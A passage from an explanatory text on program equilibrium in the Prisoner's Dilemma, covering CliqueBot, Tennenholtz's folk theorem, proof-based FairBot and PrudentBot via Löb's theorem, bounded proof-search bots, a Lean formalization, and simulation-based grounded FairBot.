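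Row could also refuse only part of the time. Suppose she gives in to Column's demand with probability 0.6, and otherwise both defect. Column then expects 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.96 from making the demand, slightly less than the 3 he could get from mutual cooperation, so he does better not to make it. If he makes it anyway, Row expects 2.06, so she loses almost nothing by refusing sometimes. Players who disagree slightly about fairness could then still cooperate some of the time. But this works only if Column reads her policy before he commits, and nobody has yet turned it into a general rule for deciding how much to learn about the other player before committing.

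## Games played by submitted programs

When both players want to commit first, making them commit at the same time can stop the race. In a program game, each player submits a program without seeing the other's. Each program then receives the other's source code and cooperates or defects, and the players receive the usual payoffs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) treats this as two nested games. The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their designers play a larger game in which each chooses a program to submit.

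### The formal definition

Let Σ be the set of programs that the rules allow, and let run(p, q) be the action that program p takes when it receives the source code of program q. If Row submits p and Column submits q, Row's payoff is

U(p, q) = u(run(p, q), run(q, p))

where u is her payoff in the original table for her action and his. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game. Row has no program that would do better against q than p does, and Column has none that would do better against p than q does.

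Duclaux and colleagues also require every program in Σ to stop and return an action, whichever program it plays against. Without this rule, two programs that each began by simulating the other might never finish.

The programs respond to each other's code, which is already fixed, and not to each other's actions. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that commitments that respond to actions can fit no outcome or more than one. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome fits both commitments. If both commit to matching, two outcomes do.

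### CliqueBot

The idea came out of attempts to say what it means for players to know that their opponents are rational. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) modelled players as computing machines that could exchange their Gödel numbers before the game. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a program's entire text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that Binmore nevertheless considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

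The economist R. P. McAfee showed in an unpublished 1984 article that a program could recognise its own text and cooperate only with copies of itself. Howard (1988) found the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Howard imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other once and receives its opponent's code beforehand. Suppose five programs always defect and the other five are copies of the self-recognising program. Under the standard payoffs, each defector scores 9 × 2 = 18, while each self-recogniser scores 4 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 22.

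Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined the equilibrium and gave the subject its name. He was thinking of software that acts for people on the internet, such as the agents that bid in online auctions. Barasz and colleagues call the self-recognising program CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code is identical to my_code:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
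```

The table gives Row's payoff for each combination of three programs. CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore the code they receive.

| | Column submits CliqueBot | Column submits DefectBot | Column submits CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row submits CliqueBot** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Row submits DefectBot** | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Row submits CooperateBot** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If both submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If Row submits any other program, including one that isn't in the table, Column's CliqueBot defects. Row then gets 2 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so she can't gain by switching. The same is true for Column, so both submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium. No program can get the 5 for exploiting a cooperator when it plays against CliqueBot.

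### How a program refers to its own code

CliqueBot needs a copy of its own text for the comparison. Pasting the text into the program doesn't work, because the pasted copy makes the program longer, so the copy is no longer complete. Howard's solution uses one piece of text twice. The program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. To test an opponent, it does the following:

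1. It checks that the first part of the opponent's code matches the quoted text.
2. It checks that the rest of the opponent's code is that same text in quotation marks.

Only a program with exactly this text passes both tests. The quotation needn't contain a further quotation of itself, because the program can reconstruct its whole text from the quoted part. Howard wrote such a program in 37 lines of BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and an end marker. Programmers call this technique quining, and Kleene's theorem about programs that use their own descriptions guarantees that it works in any general-purpose language. Tennenholtz avoided the need for quining by giving his programming language a built-in term for the program's own text.

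CliqueBot compares its opponent's source code with its own, character by character. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, observes that it will therefore defect against a copy in which someone has changed only a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces were enough. If Row and Column each write a CliqueBot in their own style, the two programs will defect against each other. Both players get 2, although both meant to cooperate and neither program has a bug.

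One fix is to give each program a list of acceptable texts, but somebody has to draw up the list beforehand and make sure that every program on it would cooperate in return. Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could differ in everything else. This also answered the objection that two identical programs are really one player, so no game takes place between them. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* extended Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as exact copies. Instead of comparing texts, FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

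Exact comparison does protect CliqueBot from impostors. Biologists have imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them generous to anyone else with one. A mutant with the beard but without the generosity could exploit them. Howard pointed out that no program can exploit CliqueBot this way, because CliqueBot checks the opponent's whole program and not a separate label. This protection works only if the opponent runs the code it displays.

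### The folk theorem

CliqueBot's method works for many other outcomes and games. Tennenholtz states the result using two conditions on a pair of payoffs. The pair is feasible if the players can produce it by some choice of actions, including random ones. It is individually rational if each player gets at least their threat value, which is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat value is 2, since a player who defects always gets at least 2, and an opponent who defects prevents them from getting more.

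Tennenholtz proved that the program equilibria of a game produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational, provided the players randomise independently.

- A player can secure their threat value by submitting a program that ignores the other's code, as DefectBot secures 2. So no equilibrium can give a player less.
- Take any feasible pair that gives both players at least their threat values. Both submit the same text: "If the other program is identical to this one, play my part in producing the target payoffs. Otherwise, hold the other player to their threat value." A player who submits anything else gets at most their threat value, so neither gains by switching.

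Game theorists call this a folk theorem because it resembles an older result about repeated games, which many of them knew before anyone published it. In a repeated game, the other players punish a deviation in later rounds. Here there is only one round, but each program can read the other's source code before it acts, so it can punish a deviation in that same round.

Kalai and colleagues removed the restriction to independent randomising. In one of their examples, two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. They would like to toss a coin for the 10, which would give each an average of 5. If instead each fights independently with probability p, each gets an average of 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which is never more than 3.125.

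In their solution, the players toss the coin themselves. Each submits a number between 0 and 1 along with the agreed plan. The mechanism adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below a half, Row fights and Column gives way, and otherwise they do the reverse. As long as Column picks his number uniformly at random, every result is equally likely whatever Row picks, so she can't rig the toss. If the plans don't match, each player falls back on the strategy that holds the other to their threat value. For this to work, the rules must stop a program from using the other's number for anything but the toss.

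Players in this version can also decline to commit and just choose an action. The other player's program can then see that they declined, but not which action they chose. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on forcing anyone to be readable.

Most of these equilibria rely on an exact match, which is why Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

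### Too many equilibria

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Column submits DefectBot, Row gets 2 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so DefectBot is one of her best replies. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains one when the players submit programs that always take those actions. Letting the players read each other's code makes mutual cooperation possible, but two players who expect each other to submit DefectBot have no reason to submit anything else.

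Many of the other equilibria give the players unequal payoffs. Suppose Row cooperates with probability x and Column with probability y. Under the standard payoffs, Row expects 2(1 − x) + 3y and Column expects 2(1 − y) + 3x. For any x and y that give both players at least 2, some pair of programs is an equilibrium with those probabilities. At one extreme, Row always cooperates and Column cooperates two thirds of the time, which gives Row 2 and Column about 3.67.

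In the earlier commitment race, Column demanded a division that gave 2.1 to Row and 3.6 to himself. That division is also an equilibrium here if both players submit the same text, which prescribes it and defects against every other text. Row would rather have 3, but she would get at most 2 by submitting something else. Simultaneous submission removes the race, but the players still have to work out which division to expect.

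The players also have to agree on the wording of their programs. Two differently written CliqueBots aren't in equilibrium with each other, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by submitting the other's text. But neither has seen the other's text. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two are unlikely to pick the same contract in silence, but fairly likely to if they can talk first.

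In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, talking achieves little, because each player gains by breaking a promise to cooperate. But if Row and Column agree to submit a particular CliqueBot, and each expects the other to do so, each loses by submitting anything else. The only enforcement their agreement needs is the rule that the submitted programs are the ones that run. They still have to agree on how to divide the gains, though, and Column may hold out for his 3.6.

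Choosing a program can be easier when fewer are allowed. In Kalai and colleagues' example of a divorce, each spouse can represent themselves, send a tough lawyer who is always aggressive, or send a flexible lawyer who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Sending the flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice and is sometimes better. The same is true of CliqueBot in the table of three programs above. But CliqueBot can be a worse choice than DefectBot if the rules allow every program. Column might submit one that cooperates only with the exact text of DefectBot, and Row would then get 5 by submitting DefectBot and 2 by submitting CliqueBot.

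### The causal reason to submit CliqueBot

Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code can seem to support functional or updateless decision theory over causal decision theory. Barasz and colleagues compare the exchange of source code to Newcomb's problem and say that alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory inspired their work. Critch concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for describing competition between algorithms that reason about each other's code.

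But a causal decision theorist who submits a program has an ordinary causal reason to submit CliqueBot, because Column's program will read it. Her submission can't affect which program he sends, but it may affect what that program does, so she should hold his program fixed but not his action.

Suppose Row thinks that Column will, with probability c, submit the same CliqueBot text as hers, and will otherwise submit DefectBot. Under causal decision theory, CliqueBot's expected payoff is 3c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + c and DefectBot's is 2, so she should submit CliqueBot if c is above zero. The choice is the same if Column might also submit CooperateBot, since both of her programs exploit it equally. She could have a reason to choose differently only if she thought he might reward some other text or punish this one.

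Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing their own program while the other's stayed the same. Nash applied the same test to actions, and a causal theorist has no objection to it. Mutual cooperation between submitted programs therefore isn't by itself evidence for FDT or UDT. Followers of any of the theories can submit CliqueBot, which doesn't follow any of them itself because it only compares two pieces of text.

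Howard thought the tournament made sense of Rapoport's argument that similar players should cooperate because they will choose alike. Another of Howard's examples suggests that similarity isn't essential. Someone could write two programs, P and Q, so that P cooperates only with Q and Q cooperates only with P. Each would then defect against an exact copy of itself. P and Q are in equilibrium because each checks the other's text, so if either player switched programs, the other player's program would defect. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium for the same reason.

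The theories can still disagree about which program to submit. Suppose Row knows that Column is her psychological twin but is also certain that he will submit DefectBot. A causal theorist is indifferent between CliqueBot and DefectBot, since both get 2 against DefectBot. An FDT player wouldn't treat Column's submission as fixed, because the same decision function produces both submissions. She would submit CliqueBot, because two CliqueBots get 3 each and two DefectBots get 2 each. So FDT may help twins reach the better equilibrium, but that outcome is an equilibrium even without FDT.

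### When the player is already a program

The causal reason disappears if Row is herself a program and Column has already read her code, because she can no longer choose what he reads. If she uses causal decision theory to decide while running, she defects, as in the earlier comparison of the theories. A conditional cooperator that predicts this also defects.

In criticizing causal decision theory, Critch notes that an algorithm outputs its decision to cooperate only after the other algorithm has read its code, which is the causal process through which it benefits. The criticism doesn't apply to a designer's choice of program, because she chooses before that process begins.

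Howard described an example with fast and slow computers. A program on a fast computer always has time to work out what a slow program will do against it, and then does the same. Under the standard payoffs, the slow program gets 3 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects, and Howard observed that it effectively faces Newcomb's problem. Its programmer does not face this problem, because her instructions can cause the fast program to cooperate. If she has a listing of the fast program, she can add an instruction to cooperate with it. If she leaves the decision to a causal calculation that the slow program makes while running, it will defect and earn 2.

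A program that can rewrite itself can influence other players' predictions by changing its code, as its designer could, but only until they read it. Suppose Column's program will copy Row's code at noon and base its prediction on that copy. If Row follows causal decision theory, she has a reason at eleven to replace her decision procedure with one that cooperates with him. By one o'clock she no longer has that reason because the change can't affect the copy, even though her payoffs are the same and she knows exactly what the change would have been worth. If Row follows FDT or UDT, she doesn't need to make the change before noon, because she would cooperate anyway if Column's cooperation depended on an accurate prediction of hers.

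## Cooperation by proof

Two CliqueBots cooperate only if their texts match character for character. But Row cares only whether Column's program will cooperate with hers, and programs with many different texts would do that. So her program could look for a mathematical proof that his will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one.

A formal proof is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Barasz and colleagues use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every program can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number, so PA can express "this program cooperates when it reads that one" as a statement about numbers. Proofs can be encoded the same way, so PA can also express "PA has a proof of φ", where φ is any statement. Logicians write this statement within PA as □φ, and they write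 PA ⊢ φ when they claim from outside the system that PA proves φ.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove that a statement is true whenever it has a proof in PA, then PA can prove the statement itself. The theorem also holds for stronger systems that include PA.

Everything PA proves is true, so "if φ has a proof, then φ" is true for every φ, but PA can't prove it for every φ. Let φ be "0 = 1". If PA proved "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. Since 0 isn't 1, this conditional is equivalent to "0 = 1 has no proof", which means that PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it matters later for the design of PrudentBot.

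Löb's theorem is most useful for statements that a proof would make true. Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure whose success depends on the patient believing in it. Suppose the patient is sure that the cure will work if she believes it will, and she forms beliefs the way PA proves statements. Löb's theorem then implies that she will come to believe in the cure, so it will work.

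The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians construct by a technique much like quining. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then φ", and assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that Ψ has one.
2. Ψ and "Ψ has a proof" together imply φ, so φ has a proof too.
3. By assumption, if φ has a proof, then φ is true. So if Ψ has a proof, φ is true.
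4. Step 3 is exactly what Ψ states, and PA can carry out this reasoning itself. So Ψ has a proof.
5. By step 3, φ is true, and PA has now proved it.

### FairBot

```
FairBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Vladimir Slepnev introduced FairBot on LessWrong in 2010. It is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is because it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate, and whatever PA proves is true. So no program can get a payoff of more than 3 against FairBot. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, they are therefore in program equilibrium.

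It isn't obvious that they cooperate. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so mutual defection looks as consistent with the code as mutual cooperation.

Barasz and colleagues settle the question with a five-line proof. Suppose Row and Column have each written a version of FairBot, called FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The symbol ∧ means "and".

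1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). This comes from reading the code. FairBot₂ cooperates if A has a proof, and FairBot₁ cooperates if B has a proof.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If A and B both have proofs, line 1 makes both of them true.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can add one more step to get a proof of A, or of B.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This joins line 3 to line 2.
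5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form □φ → φ, with "A and B" as φ, so Löb's theorem applies.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Both searches succeed, and each player gets 3.

Only line 1 depends on the programs, and it just requires each program to cooperate whenever PA proves that the other does. The players can use different programming languages, layouts, proof encodings and even axioms. In one of Barasz and colleagues' examples, a FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". But a FairBot with a false axiom isn't safe. Suppose its opponent cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. The opponent will defect, but the false axiom implies that the opponent will cooperate, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

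No matching argument leads to mutual defection. FairBot defects when PA has no proof that its opponent cooperates, so to prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would also be proving its own consistency, which it can't do.

### PrudentBot

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot. PA easily proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates too and gets 3, although it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the 5 while still cooperating with FairBot:

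```
PrudentBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
    and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot uses the test against DefectBot to detect opponents that cooperate unconditionally. CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

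The test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot for lack of a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA can't. The same is true of PrudentBot, which also defects against DefectBot for lack of a proof. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

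With PA+1, FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the test, and PA can verify that they do. That leaves only the condition FairBot uses, so the five-line argument applies again.

The table shows the outcomes under the standard payoffs. Each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | PrudentBot | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
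| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Against each of these four opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as any of the other programs.

PrudentBot can still defect against a suitable partner. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copies. But showing that it defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't prove, so PrudentBot defects against the program. Barasz and colleagues note that using a stronger system for the DefectBot test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no risk.

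Barasz and colleagues prove that a program must test its opponent on some third program if it is to defect against CooperateBot and provably cooperate with FairBot. Suppose a program considers only what is provable about how the opponent treats it, and PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. Since FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with the program, it has to treat them alike. *yet more modal combat* proposes a program without a third-party test. It cooperates if a strong system proves that the opponent cooperates and a weaker system doesn't, and otherwise defects. This program defects against CooperateBot, but if the weaker system is PA, it can't reach mutual cooperation with FairBot.

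### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer people who think FairBot's generosity towards CooperateBot is a virtue. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but you know that it almost certainly won't. Technically, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which is a CooperateBot, but nobody would feel obliged to go out and spread the cold in return.

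In the post announcing the paper, co-author Patrick LaVictoire extends the point to anything in nature that doesn't predict your actions. Such a thing is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and a sensible program shouldn't make concessions to a rock because it hasn't fallen on the program. He allows that you might care about something that can't predict you, but if you care enough to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it, you aren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

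These examples leave out third parties. In the earlier example where most players punish anyone who exploits a rock, FairBot would do better than PrudentBot, provided that everyone's proofs succeeded. So exploiting CooperateBot is right when nobody else minds, as with the virus, but a player can't tell from the two programs' code whether anybody does.

### Why there is no best program

No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

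One might hope to find a best program within a narrower class, such as the "modal agents" that Barasz and colleagues study. A modal agent acts only on what can be proved about how the opponent acts toward it and toward certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. CliqueBot isn't, because it can treat two programs differently even if they always act alike.

Even among modal agents, some opponents reward strange behavior. TrollBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 2. For any two modal agents that don't always act alike, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

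Even if we ignore opponents like TrollBot, no modal agent can make the right choice against every remaining opponent, because it can't tell some of them apart. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot, so it treats every opponent exactly as FairBot does. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, and defects against everything else, scores 5 against JustBot. A modal agent can't do this, because it has to treat JustBot and FairBot alike.

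Other agents are too slow to be predictable. Barasz and colleagues define a series of FairBots that rely on increasingly strong axioms. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot can reach mutual cooperation with only finitely many of them.

A reader of the announcement suggested cooperating by default with opponents too complicated to analyse. Another replied that this would encourage people to write defecting programs that nobody could analyse.

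Barasz and colleagues haven't ruled out that some program could meet a weaker standard. They think PrudentBot is good enough against the opponents one might expect, and that TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. This seems reasonable if people write programs to win at the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is a guess about which programs people will submit and can't be proved from the rules of the game.

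### Proof searches with a limit

No computer can run FairBot as described above, because it would have to rule out infinitely many proofs before defecting. Critch therefore studied a version, FairBotₖ, that considers only proofs of at most k characters. When he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do against each other, all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, and about 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion in small groups. It might seem that the programs would defect because a proof that one cooperates would seem to need a proof that the other does, and so on, until the search reached its limit.

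For a large enough k, both programs cooperate. Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem for statements p(k) about a number k. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters". Then:

if ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then, for some threshold K, ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough, and in proof systems where checking a proof takes time proportional to its length, growing faster than the logarithm of k is enough. Let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true, so the theorem applies.

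The proof fits within the limit once k is large enough, because the limit grows much faster than the proof. A single general argument of fixed length covers every k above the threshold, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. In binary, a million has 20 digits and a trillion has 40.

Critch also extended the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and its limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the other's code. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. If q is 0.9, that is at least 0.8, or 0.81 with independence.

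Running time is a bigger obstacle, because searching through every text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so both programs could start with a proof the players prepared in advance and finish almost at once. Preparing that proof is harder when the players have more freedom in how they write their programs.

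### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart is CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
CupodBot(k)(opponent_code):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
    the opponent defects against CupodBot(k):
        defect
    else:
        cooperate
```

CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. It defects only when the opponent provably defects, so it never gets 5 at an opponent's expense. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it never gets 0. One might expect two CupodBots to cooperate easily, since each cooperates by default.

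For large k, two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other. Let p(k) be the statement "CupodBot(k) defects against its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CupodBot(k) finds the proof and defects, so p(k) is true. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof exists. Each program is therefore certain to defect because a prediction that it will defect would come true. Two DupocBots cooperate by the same argument, with cooperation in place of defection.

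These results require a large limit on proof length. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because even the simple fact that DefectBot defects has no proof that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

DupocBot also gives other players a reason to make their programs easy to analyse. If Column's program would cooperate, but its code is too complicated for DupocBot to prove this within its limit, DupocBot defects. So Column, like the level 4 player, has to be readable by a program with limited time as well as cooperative.

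### Swapping the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, which suggests a symmetry argument. They thought the argument failed because the swap leaves the proof checker unchanged. If the proof system's axioms treat the two actions differently, the shortest proof that a program cooperates might be longer than the shortest proof that the swapped version defects.

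Duclaux and colleagues avoided this difficulty in November 2026 by specifying a proof system, S, in which the two actions play exactly the same part. S consists of PA with one constant for each action and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without saying which is which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The argument then has four steps:

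1. Exchange the actions in both programs. Every proof search now looks for the mirror image of its former target, with the same limit, so it succeeds exactly when it did before. Each program therefore takes the opposite action.
2. The exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. So the action CupodBot takes against DupocBot is the opposite of the action DupocBot takes against CupodBot.
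3. One of them therefore cooperates and the other defects.
4. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't be the one that cooperates.

DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0 for any k. The table shows the other outcomes for large k, with the left-hand program's payoff first.

| | DupocBot | CupodBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

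CupodBot does no better than DupocBot against any of these opponents. Because it cooperates by default, it scores 3 less than DupocBot does when the opponent is DupocBot, and 3 less when the opponent is CupodBot.

### The Lean formalization

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand. Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, but they do have to check that ten basic definitions, such as that of a proof's length, mean what they should.

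About 96,000 of the lines prove that S can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of such a verification grows in proportion to that of the proof. The Lean version proves a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the bounded Löb argument uses this result only for proofs far shorter than k.

The work also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues that DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", cooperates with CooperateBot. For large k, DIMCID defects against every program. If DIMCID provably defects, then "I cooperate" is provably false, and an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So a proof that DIMCID defects would lead it to defect, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. An agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the smaller bill for the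 same reason.

### Outcomes that depend on the length of a proof

Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program's pairing with itself, and determined the results of 69. The other nine depend on an open question about how long certain proofs have to be.

The difficulty arises when a program cooperates only because its own search has failed. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. No such proof exists for DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. This requires proving that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing.

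Proving that a search for a proof fails can take a longer proof than the search allowed. For example, suppose a program looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proved statement would be false, which can't happen in a sound system. So it finds no proof and defects, which means that "This program defects" is true but has no proof of k characters or fewer.

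For CupodTrollBot, the answer depends on how briefly S can prove a limited form of consistency: that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. For any particular n, S can prove this by checking every proof up to that length, but that takes an enormous amount of space. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof must be at least as long as some fixed positive power of n, but nobody knows whether it can be as short as about n. If DupocBot can prove within its limit that CupodTrollBot cooperates, S must have a consistency proof about that short, and both programs cooperate. Otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 5.

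PrudentBot has the same problem. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with limited searches exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. The original could use a stronger system, PA+1, to show that an opponent's search fails. The bounded version has no stronger system to use and can only search with a higher limit. If the necessary proofs fit within k characters, bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies, much as the original cooperates with FairBot. If they don't fit, it defects against all fourteen programs in the published comparison, including itself.

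A much higher limit for the DefectBot test alone might solve this, because S could then check every short proof for a contradiction. But Duclaux and colleagues' results are for a PrudentBot with the same limit on both searches.

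## Cooperation by simulation

A program that searches for proofs needs an opponent whose code it can reason about. Row's program could find out what Column's will do more directly, by running it. The obvious design gives Column's program Row's code as input and copies the result:

```
CopyingBot(opponent_code):
    run the opponent on CopyingBot's code
    do whatever the opponent did
```

CopyingBot works well if Row submits it first and Column reads it before writing his program. He gets 3 if his program cooperates with hers and 2 if it defects, so he writes one that cooperates. But if both submit CopyingBot, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on. Each run waits for the next to finish, so none ever produces an action. FairBot avoids this problem, though it looks just as circular, because proving something about a program doesn't require running it.

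### A small chance of cooperating at once

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this by adding a biased coin toss. In his program, ε-grounded FairBot, ε (epsilon) is a small probability that the player chooses:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent_code):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent on GroundedFairBot's code
        do whatever the opponent did
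```

When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations. The probability that the chain continues past n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The last run in the chain cooperates without simulating anyone. Each earlier run copies the action of the run it called, so both programs always cooperate. On average this takes (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations, which is 9 if ε is 10% and 99 if ε is 1%.

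Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. The grounded program plays a similar repeated game in its simulations, and only the final round is real. He converts other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies.

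### Why cooperating is the best reply

Suppose Row submits the grounded program, and Column submits one that cooperates with it with probability q. Column's program can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input both times, namely Row's code. Row's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Under the standard payoffs, Column gets 2 whenever he defects, plus 3 whenever Row cooperates, so he expects

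2(1 − q) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 2 + 3ε + q(1 − 3ε)

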